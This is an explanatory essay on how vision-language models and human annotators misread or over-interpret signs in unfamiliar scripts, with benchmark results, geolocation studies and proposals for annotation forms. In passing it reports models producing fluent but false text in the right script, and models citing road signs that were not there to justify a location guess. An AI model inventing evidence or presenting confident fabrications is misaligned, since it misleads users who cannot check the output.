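SEA-Vision, the test with eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, shows why a low score shouldn't automatically be put down to the script. Yue and colleagues report the percentage of correct answers to questions about text in scenes:

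| Language | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.9% | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| Chinese | 49.3% | 64.4% | 56.4% |
| Filipino | 18.5% | 24.1% | 20.1% |
| Thai | 17.9% | 28.5% | 29.9% |
| Lao | 13.3% | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Khmer | 11.3% | 15.7% | 28.9% |
| Burmese | 8.2% | 11.7% | 25.7% |

The models did about as badly on Filipino as on Thai, even though Filipino uses the Latin alphabet. They can evidently read Filipino, because it had the lowest error of all eleven languages when Yue and colleagues had models transcribe documents. They must have failed on the Filipino questions for another reason, perhaps by misunderstanding them or phrasing the answers badly. Khmer, Lao and Burmese had the highest errors on documents, so poor reading is at least part of the problem in those languages. The scenes are also edited photographs, in which software replaced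 the original writing with a translation.

Singh (2026), in *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, gives a reason to distrust scores on rendered text. Singh tested ten systems on 100 clean images of Hindi sentences and on 300 scans of real print, using chrF++, a measure of overlap in short runs of characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. On the clean images every system scored between 91 and 98. The scans spread them out:

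| System | Clean rendered text | Real scans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.5 | 58.5 |
| EasyOCR (traditional) | 93.6 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 93.8 | 10.4 |

Singh concludes that tests on rendered text make models seem much better at reading Devanagari than they are. But the scans differ from the rendered text in language, length and typeface as well as image quality, because they show single words and short phrases of Sanskrit from old books. It is harder to explain the large gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 by these differences, since both models were given the same scans. Singh also tried LlamaParse, a document-reading service, but left it out of the results because it returned Latin letters for every image.

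Error rates can differ as much between scripts within one country as between scripts from different continents. On *IndicVisionBench* (2025), Llama 4 had a character error rate of 9 percent in Hindi, 45 percent in Malayalam and 89 percent in Odia. All of these numbers apply only to the models named. Developers have since released stronger models, some of which may read Odia or Khmer well.

### How far models resemble annotators

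Some of these failures look like the human responses to the Tbilisi sign.

| Annotator's response | Closest model behaviour |
|---|---|
| Omission | Empty answers, mainly from dots.ocr |
| Misidentification | Georgian transcribed as Thai, or Kazakh called Arabic |
| Marking as foreign or strange | Not measured in these tests |
| Confident over-interpretation | Real but wrong words in Greek and Arabic |
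| Admitted uncertainty | Not measured in these tests |

The table has two gaps because the tests asked for transcriptions or short answers. A model that writes Devanagari when asked to transcribe a Gujarati sign might still correctly caption the photograph "a shop with a sign in an Indian script".

Models resemble annotators least when they produce wrong text in the right script. An annotator who has never learned Khmer can't type a fluent line of false Khmer. They can only write something in English, such as "strange writing", which shows readers that they didn't understand the sign. Readers get no such warning from GPT-4.1's false Khmer. People also generally know when they can't read something, whereas most of the systems in GlotOCR Bench hardly ever returned an empty answer, even for scripts they had no success with.

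The causes also seem to differ, though both loosely involve a lack of exposure. An annotator misses the meaning of a Georgian sign because they never learned Georgian, while a model may fail because its training included too little Georgian text. None of these studies examined whether the models' mistakes came from annotators' mistakes. That would be an odd explanation for script substitution, since English captions that call Gujarati writing "scribbles" or leave it out don't train a model to write Devanagari.

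Human decisions could still contribute less directly. Under a rule like TextOCR's full stop, a model trained on the dataset would see Gujarati letters without their transcription. The training data would have this gap even if every annotator followed the rule and misread nothing.

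## When writing is taken as evidence of culture

People and models can use writing as a clue to where a photograph comes from and who is in it. The look of a script is enough to suggest a country or a religion, even to someone who can't read it. A wrong guess about either can end up in the description of a person, whereas a bad transcription affects only a line of text.

### From a sign to a person

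Suppose a photograph shows a man in a grey jacket outside a shop in Birmingham, England. The sign reads کتابیں, Urdu for "books". An annotator who can't read it writes "A Muslim man outside a shop in the Middle East". Getting from the photograph to that caption takes four steps of inference, which the annotator may not notice.

| Step | Annotator's conclusion | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the script | The sign is in Arabic script | None |
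| Assign a language | The sign is in Arabic | It is in Urdu, and Arabic doesn't use its last letter, ں |
| Assign a country and religion | The shop is in the Middle East and its owners are Muslim | Urdu speakers live in Pakistan, India, Britain and elsewhere, and not all are Muslim |
| Describe the people | The man is Muslim | He may be a customer, a passer-by or a delivery driver |

Models go wrong at the first two steps when they transcribe Georgian as Thai or mistake Kazakh written in Arabic script for Arabic. Learning to read the sign would correct the language but not the last two steps, because the word "books" is not evidence of the man's religion.

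The later steps would be risky even if the sign were in Arabic, which many countries use and millions of Christians speak and write. Migrants also put up signs in the languages they grew up with, and a beach resort in Turkey may have signs in Russian for its guests. The writer who saw Arabic on a poster and described a man as an investor from Dubai got the script and language right but had no evidence of the man's nationality.

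The chance of error grows with each step. If each step is right 80 percent of the time when the earlier ones are right, all four are right only about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Mistakes can also cancel out, so the man in Birmingham may happen to be Muslim, but the caption would still be an unwarranted inference.

### Locating a street

Guessing where a photograph was taken from the script it shows works for some scripts but not for others. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 street photographs, 100 come from Georgia, and 80 of those show Georgian writing. Five of the other 9,900 also show it, perhaps outside Georgian restaurants abroad. Someone who guesses "Georgia" whenever they see the script will be right 80 times out of 85. If 2,000 of the photographs show Arabic script and 300 of those come from Egypt, someone who guesses "Egypt" whenever they see Arabic script will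 be right only 15 percent of the time.

*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that signs and language greatly help both people and models work out where a photograph was taken. In *From Pixels to Places* (2025), researchers hid the shop names, other signs and number plates in street photographs from around the world. City-level accuracy fell by 22 to 28 percent for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their median error grew by more than 100 kilometres.

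This loss could come from hiding the script or from hiding the words. A similar experiment on 120 photographs from South Korea, in *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), suggests that it comes from hiding the words. All seven models became less accurate when the text was hidden, especially at placing a photograph within 100 metres or one kilometre. Korean letters look the same in Seoul and Busan, so the models had presumably been using the names of shops and streets.

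Signs can also mislead. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Holland, Michigan, where the signs may suggest the Netherlands while everything around them looks North American. To test such conflicts, they used an image-editing model to make four altered copies of each of 5,111 scenes, then asked 20 models for the coordinates of every version. The table compares three of the copies with the fourth, which lacks the selected text.

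| Replacement text | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| Fits the real place or its language | 379 km smaller |
| Unrelated to any place | 959 km larger |
| Points to a different place | 1,577 km larger |

The median error was 282 kilometres on the original scenes and 1,347 kilometres on those with misleading text. But the models were not simply guessing the place suggested by the signs. Where Li and colleagues could find that false place on a map, between 6.5 and 20.1 percent of guesses were within 50 kilometres of it, depending on the model.

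In about three-quarters of the scenes, the original writing gave clues, such as a local script, that narrowed the location to a language or cultural region without naming a place. But the misleading replacements changed the wording, and often the place names, so the results don't show how much the script matters.

Serbian would allow a cleaner test, because APOTEKA and АПОТЕКА are the same word for "pharmacy" in its two scripts. Researchers could swap one for the other in a photograph of Belgrade. A model that changed its guess from Belgrade to Moscow would be responding to the script and ignoring the spelling, since the Russian word is аптека.

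Models sometimes make the opposite inference, from the place to the writing. *GeoRC* (2026), a study of how models explain their location guesses, describes models that reported road signs in a particular language when there were none. The researchers think models often list details to justify a guess they have already made. A description that mentions "signs in Arabic" therefore doesn't prove that the model saw any.

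### The same question in three scripts

Punjabi speakers in India mostly write in Gurmukhi, an Indic script, while those in Pakistan mostly use Shahmukhi, a form of Arabic script. Many people online and abroad write Punjabi in Latin letters, or Roman script. PuMVR, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, has every question in all three scripts.

*Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) presents a version of the benchmark with 375 questions, and *Not Truly Multilingual* (Singh, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 1,000. The larger version is more reliable because two paid native speakers of Punjabi or Urdu, who had not written the questions, checked all 1,000. However, its scores come from a fixed set of 375 questions and are almost identical to those in the smaller version.

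| Model | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Roman | Right in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9% | 88.5% | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 84.5% | 90.1% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.7% | 86.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 83.5% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.0% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 41.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 71.2% | 63.5% | 61.1% | 41.3% |
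| InternVL2.5-26B | 58.9% | 45.6% | 59.7% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 62.1% | 45.9% | 60.3% | 27.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 51.2% | 48.5% | 59.7% | 24.8% |

The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst scripts ranged from 4.1 percentage points for Qwen2-VL-72B to 16.3 for Llama. Shahmukhi scores averaged 7.7 points below Gurmukhi scores, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of the ten models.

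Weak models get low rates in the last column even without large differences between scripts. A model that answers 80 percent of the questions correctly in each script will answer 80 percent correctly in all three scripts if it always fails on the same ones, but only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, if its failures in the three scripts are unrelated. Kimi-VL answered only 48.5 percent of the Shahmukhi questions correctly, so its rate could not have been higher than that.

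Qwen2-VL-72B is more interesting. It had the smallest gap between scripts but answered only 54.7 percent of the questions correctly in all three, close to the 53.3 percent that unrelated failures would produce. Its similar averages hide the fact that it often failed on different questions in different scripts. (Part of the drop may come from missing answers, which Singh and colleagues excluded from the accuracy scores and which affected this model more than most.)

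These results mainly measure how well the model understands the questions. Without the picture, GPT-4o still chose the right answer 74.1 percent of the time in Gurmukhi, 69.9 percent in Shahmukhi and 62.4 percent in Roman (guessing would give 25 percent). Adding the picture raised the first two scores by the same 16.8 points, so the gap between them didn't change. About 95 percent of the pictures are AI-generated, so the scores may not carry over to photographs. Singh and colleagues mention other possible causes of the gap, such as less training text in Shahmukhi. A model trained on less Shahmukhi text can fail on a Shahmukhi question without assuming anything about the person who wrote it.

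### From Sikh to Islamic features

The paper on the smaller version also reports that GPT-4o concentrated on Sikh features when asked in Gurmukhi about a picture of a festival, and on Islamic ones when asked the same question about the same picture in Shahmukhi. This suggests that the model inferred a religion from the script of the question and then interpreted the picture to fit it.

This would be a striking result, but the evidence is a single sentence. Singh and colleagues give no count or transcript and don't identify the picture. The paper on the larger version doesn't repeat the claim.

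The script may not have been the only difference, either. In a festival question they print, about a bonfire, the Gurmukhi version uses a word of Sanskrit origin for "connected", ਸੰਬੰਧਿਤ, while the Shahmukhi version uses one of Arabic origin, متعلق. This makes the Shahmukhi more natural for readers in Pakistan, but a model could respond to the vocabulary as well as the letters.

In a related experiment, models explained their reasoning in five steps before answering 225 of the questions. Compared with answering directly, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 20.4 points in Shahmukhi but hardly changed in Gurmukhi. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 34.4 points in Gurmukhi and none in Shahmukhi. The scores show that explanations interfere with answers differently in each script, but they don't show which cultural features the models mentioned. The researchers list a limit of 128 tokens (short chunks of text) for every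 model. If that limit also applied here, some explanations may have run out of space before reaching an answer.

The association has some basis, since Gurmukhi has close ties to Sikhism and most people who write Shahmukhi are Muslim. A model might reasonably use the script to guess which customs a user knows. But more than a third of people in Indian Punjab are Hindu, and a picture shows the same festival whoever asks about it.

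PuMVR also has a test in which the script in the picture changes. The questions are about the writing, such as the name of a café on a board. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

| Model | Script in the picture | Question in Gurmukhi | Question in Shahmukhi | Question in Roman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gurmukhi | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | Shahmukhi | 75 | 90 | 95 |
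| GPT-4o | Roman | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Gurmukhi | 90 | 40 | 95 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Shahmukhi | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Roman | 75 | 45 | 90 |

Llama could evidently read most of the Gurmukhi signs, since it correctly answered 90 percent of the Gurmukhi questions about them, but it often failed when the question was in Shahmukhi. All the scores are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 questions per combination, so a five-point difference would be a single answer. The test measures reading, so researchers would have to ask about a café's customers to find out whether a Shahmukhi sign makes a model describe them as Muslim.

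### Flags and landmarks

*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to misleading clues about culture. Its test, ConfusedTourist, uses flags and landmarks, not writing, but a flag, like a script, can suggest a country without showing where the main object comes from.

The researchers started with 243 pictures of dishes, traditional clothes and musical instruments from more than 50 countries. They added a flag, a landmark or both from another country, which brought the total to 5,451 images. In some, they pasted a small picture into a corner. In others, an image generator placed the object in a new scene, such as a dish on a table with a foreign flag behind it. They asked models to name the object and its country of origin. They tested 14 settings, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

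The table shows how often five of them named the right country. "Near" and "far" refer to the distance between the object's country and the country of the added flag or landmark.

| Model | Original | Landmark pasted, near | Flag pasted, far | Flag pasted, near | Flag in generated scene, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 63.0% | 64.5% | 49.8% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 55.0% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 24.2% |
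| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 52.1% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 47.4% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 38.4% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 5.7% |

Flags misled the models much more than landmarks did. A pasted flag from a distant country mostly did not mislead GPT-5 and Gemini, but one from a nearby country did, where the wrong answer was more plausible. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave the wrong country for an image with a pasted flag, it named the flag's country about 94 percent of the time.

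Following a pasted flag is partly reasonable, since recipe websites and menus often use flags to show where a dish comes from. The generated scenes avoid this problem, but the generator may also have altered the object. Accuracy also fell considerably in generated scenes with landmarks, but Irawan and colleagues describe no generated scenes without a foreign clue, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the generator.

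They also read some of Gemini's reasoning. Given a garment and the flag of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the model favoured that country because of the flag, then looked for a Congolese name for the garment. An annotator who mistakes an Urdu sign for Arabic and then describes everyone near it as Arab would be reasoning in the same way. Telling models to judge the object and ignore its surroundings helped only sometimes.

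Signs might have a weaker effect than flags, because a flag stands for one country and many countries may use the same script. The effect might also be stronger, because signs are a normal part of a street and a model may be less likely to discount them.

### What models assume about people

Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) study the last step, from a setting to the people in it, in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*. They used sets of images that show the same person in different places, such as a church, mosque, synagogue and Hindu temple. Other sets varied the country or income level. They asked models to list the person's moral, ethical and political values. Because the person's appearance is constant within a set, systematic differences in the answers should come from the setting.

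To measure the differences, the researchers compared the lists of values for each pair of settings:

sensitivity = 1 − (values in both lists) / (distinct values in either list)

If a model lists faith, family and honesty for a man in a church, and faith, family and order for the same man in a mosque, the lists share two of four distinct values, so the sensitivity is 0.5. The researchers average this score over all pairs.

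A model can score high on sensitivity to setting even when its answers vary mostly at random. For ethical values in religious settings, LLaVA-v1.6 scored 0.79 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.60, but LLaVA's answers varied nearly as much when the setting stayed the same. This random variation accounted for at least 98 percent of LLaVA's apparent sensitivity, while almost all of Qwen2.5-VL's came from the setting. Qwen2.5-VL listed more values related to caring for others when the setting was a church, and more related to loyalty and sanctity when it was a Hindu temple or Shinto shrine.

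Some settings also made the descriptions less warm. On a 0-to-1 measure of how warm the words are, Qwen3.6-27B's descriptions of people's ethical values scored 0.93 when the people were in a church and 0.52 when the same people were in a Hindu temple.

Howard and colleagues then compared the models' answers with international surveys of people's values. Poorer respondents to the World Values Survey express more support for authority than richer ones, but all six models in the main comparison tended to assign such values to people in wealthier settings. For people who looked Middle Eastern, four of the six put the income groups in the wrong order more often than chance. Gemma-3-12B matched the survey's order 19 percent of the time for them and 85 percent for Black people (chance would be 50 percent). The researchers suggest that these models may assign faith, family and deference to Middle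 Eastern people whatever the setting. If so, a person's appearance could outweigh any nearby sign.

The study did not vary writing, so it can't show whether an Arabic sign has the same effect as a mosque. When a sentence naming the setting replaced the picture, answers about religion and income matched the surveys less well, but answers about nationality sometimes matched them better. The name of a country was evidently enough to bring up a model's assumptions about its people. A sign that names a country might do the same if the model can read it.

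Older evidence of links between text and people comes from units, or "neurons", inside CLIP. The Decoder reported that some of them respond to the names of countries and cities as well as to local buildings, clothing and the faces of common ethnic groups. In its 2021 article on these neurons, OpenAI described one for the Middle East that was associated with terrorism, and warned that such associations could lead to the denigration of groups. If Arabic lettering activates a neuron like this, an ordinary shop sign could cause a system built on the model to treat a photograph as more threatening. The neuron does not prove that this happens, and OpenAI's warning concerns possible harm, not a known case of someone being hurt by a misread sign.

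A test can distinguish what a model detects in an image from what it associates with the region. The dataset in *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) pairs each image from the Middle East and North Africa with one true statement and two that would be plausible in the region but are false for that image, all in both English and Arabic. For a photograph of a pharmacy in Amman, a false statement might be that a man outside is selling prayer beads. A model that labels this statement true is relying on associations with Amman rather than on the photograph.

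Statements about values are harder to check, since no photograph shows whether a man respects authority. Even a model that matched the surveys perfectly could give only the average for a group. Gemma-4-31B declined to answer more than 90 percent of the questions about people's values, and Howard and colleagues think refusing may be the better response when an answer would stereotype someone.

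## Ways to collect better descriptions

COCO's instructions didn't tell annotators what to do about a sign they couldn't read. The cheapest remedy is to give them a way to report it. Other remedies are to bring in someone who can read the script, use a search engine or a model, or keep better records. The projects that have tried these methods worked mostly with food, clothing, festivals and translated captions, so they offer only indirect evidence about signs.

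### Letting annotators say they can't read a sign

An annotator looking at the Georgian sign in Tbilisi should answer separately whether the letters are clear and whether they can read them. "Clear, but I can't read it" means the text is unread, and "not clear" means it is illegible. A single question about legibility mixes unread text with illegible text, as can happen in COCO-Text.

Annotators who don't know a script may misjudge whether text in it is legible. The Arabic letters ب, ت and ث differ only in their dots, so a sign whose dots have blurred away can still look sharp to someone who can't read Arabic. A reader of the script should be able to overrule the annotator's judgment.

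This option should reduce misidentification and over-interpretation, because annotators no longer have to make something up to finish the sentence. It doesn't help when they don't notice a sign at all, so the form could also ask whether there is any writing in the picture, which takes a few seconds to answer.

Annotators will keep guessing if they expect to lose money for admitting ignorance. Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, paid people $10 to $15 an hour, including for work that was later excluded. Their dataset, CulturalVQA, has 2,378 questions about photographs from 11 countries. Before writing a question, annotators marked whether they were familiar, somewhat familiar or unfamiliar with what the picture showed. People answering the questions had to give their best guess if they didn't know, then mark whether they thought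 it was correct ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), so that later users could see how confident they were.

Annotators could also skip photographs that were irrelevant to their culture or whose contents they didn't recognise. They skipped 19.64 percent of those they saw for these two reasons combined. A separate button for each reason would have shown how many they skipped because of unfamiliarity.

Halperin and Lukin also asked their writers how confident they were about each thing they listed. Such ratings are most useful when somebody checks a sample of them, because people can be sure and wrong, like the Dutch annotators who called American football rugby. Suppose annotators confidently label 40 signs "Arabic", and people who read the languages find that 30 are in Arabic and 10 in Urdu or Persian. The annotators were right about the script every time, but about the language only 75 percent of the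 time. For unchecked signs, the researchers could then keep "Arabic script" and drop the claim about the language.

### Finding people who can read it

The most direct remedy is to send the photograph to someone who reads the script. That person can correct a misidentification, replace "foreign writing" with the actual words, and add what the annotator didn't know enough to include. They may still leave the sign out of a caption because they consider it unimportant, so the instructions must require the text.

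The reading itself costs little. If 10,000 photographs contain 300 clear signs that the annotators couldn't read, and a reader earning $15 an hour needs a minute for each, the total is $75. But if the signs are in 20 scripts, each reader has about 15 minutes of work, and finding, instructing and paying 20 people for it will probably cost far more than $75. Teams building different datasets could share readers to spread this cost.

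Recruitment was slow even for Dutch. Van Miltenburg and colleagues spent $821.40 and 116 days to get 10,070 valid descriptions from 72 participants. They also removed 60 participants, most of them for ungrammatical Dutch. Many had apparently used Google Translate, which turned "A couple kisses" into the Dutch for "a couple of kisses". At the same rate, collecting five descriptions for each of the 31,783 photographs in Flickr30K would cost about $13,000 and take about five years.

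Awal and colleagues began by spending about a month testing their instructions with workers in India on Mechanical Turk. When they expanded to other countries, they found almost no active workers outside the United States, Canada, India and Brazil, and had little success in the Philippines, Indonesia, Japan, Germany, France, China, Iran and Morocco. They then recruited through Masakhane, an African organisation for language technology, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. This meant running workshops, answering long email threads and coordinating people across time zones. They also discarded much of the work from Mechanical Turk, where it was harder to give workers timely feedback.

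For *CVQA*, Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) recruited contributors through their own professional networks. The questions cover 30 countries and 31 languages in 13 scripts. Contributors had to speak the language fluently and know the local culture, and a second person from the same country and language group checked every entry. The work was voluntary, but people who supplied at least 100 validated questions or managed several groups became co-authors.

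| | Dutch captions | CulturalVQA | CVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 72 | 66 | 76 |
| Found through | A crowdsourcing platform | Mechanical Turk, Masakhane and Mila | Researchers' networks |
| Reward | $0.05 a description | $10 to $15 an hour | Co-authorship for large contributions |
| Result | 10,070 descriptions | 2,378 questions, 7,206 answers | 10,374 questions |

Co-authorship is a good reward for students and researchers, but few other people have much use for it. A project also can't rely on it to collect millions of captions.

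Neither CulturalVQA nor CVQA shows how well its contributors read signs. CVQA's 13 scripts are the ones its questions are written in, and the signs in its photographs may use others. CVQA contributors also had to blur any text that gave away the answer, so someone asking what the Tbilisi shop sells would have had to hide its sign. That makes sense in a test of cultural knowledge, but it means such questions don't test whether someone can read the sign.

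Recruiting annotators by country isn't precise enough for reading signs. CVQA's Indian questions use five scripts, and someone who reads Hindi in Devanagari may be unable to read a shop sign in Tamil. A project that needs signs read should recruit by script first and then by language, because someone who reads Arabic can sound out much of an Urdu sign without understanding it.

Someone also has to match each sign with a person who reads its script. The first annotator or software could guess the script, though models sometimes mistake Georgian for Thai. A wrong guess does little harm at this stage, because a Thai reader will see at once that a Georgian sign isn't Thai and can send it back.

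### Recording what annotators can read

Recording which languages annotators read helps explain why they leave things out of captions, though it doesn't improve the captions by itself. If an annotator who reads Georgian doesn't mention a Georgian pharmacy sign, the reason can't be that they were unable to read it.

Complete records are hard to get, even from committed contributors. Romero and colleagues sent their 76 annotators an anonymous questionnaire about their backgrounds and had 36 responses when they wrote the paper. About 89 percent of those who responded had lived in the country they described for more than 16 years. The published figures don't show whether the other 40 were similar.

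Publishing details about individual contributors could compromise their privacy. CVQA has about two contributors for each of its 39 combinations of country and language. In a group that small, age and gender could be enough to identify someone, especially when many contributors are named as authors. Romero and colleagues published only totals, which reduces this risk but prevents researchers from connecting a particular caption with what its writer knew.

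The project can avoid most of the conflict by asking annotators only which scripts they read. It doesn't need their nationality, religion or exact age to interpret a description that omits a sign. With each annotation, it can publish whether the annotator could read the script in question. It can keep the full list of scripts private, since a list may identify someone who is, for example, the only person in the project who reads both Georgian and Khmer.

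People may also exaggerate their reading ability, particularly if reading a script gets them better-paid work. The participants who submitted machine-translated Dutch show the risk is real. A short reading test would catch some of them, but others could pass a simple test with a translation app, so later checks by other readers matter more.

### Keeping several descriptions

Flickr30K and COCO already have five captions per photograph. Keeping all five preserves a detail that only one person mentioned and can make an invented one stand out. It doesn't help much with an unfamiliar script if all five people come from the same pool. If a share r of the pool can read the script, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen annotators can read it is:

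1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Share of the pool that reads the script | Chance that at least one of five can |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 97% |

If 1 percent of annotators can read Georgian, a project needs 299 annotators for a 95 percent chance of including one who can. Recruiting a Georgian reader directly is clearly better value.

When one of the annotators can read the script, the dataset should keep every caption and record who could read the writing, rather than choose a caption by majority vote. If four people write "shop" and the one who read the sign writes "pharmacy", the captions don't contradict each other. Even if the four had written "bakery", the person who read the sign would have better evidence.

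People who know a culture also disagree and make mistakes. Awal and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer in CulturalVQA matched the other answers to the same question. Average agreement was above 80 percent for Iran, but only 61.76 percent for Nigeria and 56.05 percent for Rwanda.

These numbers don't mean that 44 percent of the Rwandan answers were wrong. When annotators were asked for the local name of an object that people were beating in a photograph from Nigeria, they answered "Ìlù", "Igba" and "drums". Ìlù is a drum in Yoruba culture and Igba is a drum in Igbo culture, so the answers may reflect the annotators' different backgrounds. The judge was also imperfect. It agreed with people 73 to 79 percent of the time when Awal and colleagues tested it on answers from three models.

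Other disagreements look more like uncertainty, since people can know a country well without being experts on its agriculture. For example, three annotators named three different places when asked which part of Rwanda grows more of the crops in a picture.

Signs should produce fewer disagreements of this kind, because two readers can compare their transcriptions letter by letter. If they agree on the letters but one translates აფთიაქი as "pharmacy" and the other as "chemist's", both translations can stay. If they disagree on the letters, a third reader can check the sign, which may turn out to be less legible than it seemed. Readers' errors are a good reason to have a second reader, but they don't make a guess by someone who can't read the sign any more reliable.

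### Looking things up

Some annotators can look up what they don't know. *Culture in a Frame* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes *C³B*, a comics-based test of cultural knowledge whose annotators must check Wikipedia when they don't know the culture behind something in a picture. They may label it only if it matches what they find, and must otherwise skip it.

This rule is meant to prevent misidentification and invented details. An annotator who thinks a garment is a Japanese kimono has to compare it with a description before calling it one. But skipping an item replaces a doubtful label with an omission, and a later user can't tell whether the annotator missed the item or looked it up without success. A note such as "looked up, not found" would preserve that information.

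The results give only modest support for the rule. Five students, all from Asian countries, annotated images for a test that covers 77 cultures. Two of them labelled the cultures and objects in 1,023 AI-generated comic pages. The other three reviewed the labels, and the team changed them on 237 pages (23 percent). After a later check of the questions and answers, the team revised the material for 755 pages (73.8 percent). Song and colleagues didn't compare annotators who followed the rule with others who didn't, so the figures mainly show that review was still necessary.

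Unlike reviewers of real photographs, these reviewers could also consult the instructions from which the software had generated each picture, such as one asking for a Brazilian footballer in a Scottish kilt. Even so, a sample question in the paper lists "Arabian sheikhs in a Brazilian" as an object, apparently a fragment of such an instruction.

Signs in unfamiliar scripts are hard to look up because annotators don't know how to type the text. They can compare the letters with charts of the world's scripts, which may be enough to recognise Georgian. They can also use a visual search or a translation app, although the result depends on how well the software reads the script. Searching can't recover letters that have worn away, and it doesn't help annotators who never suspect that they are wrong, such as someone who is sure that an Urdu sign is in Arabic.

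Paying per photograph also discourages annotators from searching. At five cents a photograph, adding a two-minute search to each one would cut the Dutch annotators' maximum of $10 an hour to $1.30. To keep earnings at $10 an hour, the researchers would have to pay 38 cents for each photograph that included a search. They could pay for searches separately, or pay by the hour as Awal and colleagues did.

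### Starting from a model's transcription

A model can produce a first transcription, which a reader then corrects. This could reduce omissions, because software can look for writing in every photograph, including on signs that the annotators never mentioned. It could also speed up the reader's work.

Manea and colleagues provide some evidence on how fast annotators work, though for translated captions. For their MultiInpaintCOCO dataset, native speakers corrected machine translations of English captions into 13 languages. The speakers reported spending 6 to 12 hours per language on 953 pairs of captions, or about 11 to 23 seconds per caption. The researchers had told them to expect six hours, so the reported times may be too low. Students received 125 percent of the median wage in the country where the work took place.

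Correcting machine output is faster, but people who do it tend to keep the output's structure, as Manea and colleagues acknowledge. A tired reader may similarly accept a plausible wrong word in a transcription. To measure this, a project could have readers transcribe every tenth sign before they see the model's version. If those transcriptions are more accurate than the corrected drafts, the drafts are making readers less accurate.

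The checker must be able to read the script. Song and colleagues used a model to draft statements about objects that seemed out of place, and one draft said that a Japanese katana should not be in Japan. Anyone who knows what a katana is can catch that error, but catching fluent, false Khmer like the text GPT-4.1 produced requires someone who reads Khmer.

Drafts can also narrow what people collect. For an early version of CulturalVQA, Awal and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from captions, object labels and other information about the pictures. GPT-4 then answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly for countries such as India, Germany and Poland. The researchers found the questions required only a rough understanding of the pictures and switched to questions written by people. A model may also leave out signs it can't read, so the reader needs to see the whole photograph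 as well as the draft.

### Banning words and correcting translations

One cheaper way to improve the wording of captions without bringing in anyone who can read the signs is to ban the word "foreign". The organisers of the Japanese captioning project did this, according to van Miltenburg and colleagues.

The ban on words like "foreign" makes sense for the people who will read the captions. A description of a street in Chicago shouldn't call the street foreign merely because its writer lives in Osaka. But a worker who can't read a sign may then write "a shop with a sign" instead of "a shop with a foreign sign". The word "foreign" would at least have hinted that the writer found the sign unfamiliar. Without it, the caption looks the same as one by someone who read the sign and didn't think it worth quoting.

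It would be better to ask annotators to replace "foreign" with whatever they know about the script. They could write "a sign in Latin letters", or report in a separate field that they can't read the sign. The caption would then no longer treat the annotator's country as the default, and the dataset would still record what the annotator didn't know.

The other measure is to have native speakers correct translated captions. This works well for grammar and vocabulary. The editors of MultiInpaintCOCO could also see the pictures, and they kept lists of problems. But the pictures come from COCO, whose scenes are mostly North American, so a Hindi editor will rarely see a sign in Devanagari. Manea and colleagues warn that a model may do well on these captions without handling a language well in its own cultural setting.

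CVQA's contributors chose the photographs themselves, preferably from their own collections. This changes which places and signs appear in the dataset, as well as the language of the text. Collecting data this way takes far more work than correcting a translation, and the pictures still reflect what the contributors considered typical or interesting.

### A form for one sign

The form below combines several of these remedies for the Tbilisi photograph. The first annotator reads only Latin script, and the second reads Georgian.

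| Field | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the writing? | On a board above the shop door | On a board above the shop door |
| Are the letters clear? | Yes | Yes |
| Can you read them? | No | Yes |
| Script | Perhaps Thai (unsure) | Georgian (sure) |
| Language | Don't know | Georgian (sure) |
| Exact text | Blank | აფთიაქი |
| Meaning in English | Blank | Pharmacy |
| Basis for the answer | The shape of the letters | Reading the sign |
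| Looked anything up? | No | No |
| Caption | A woman in a red coat walks past a shop with a sign above the door. | A woman in a red coat walks past a pharmacy with a Georgian sign. |

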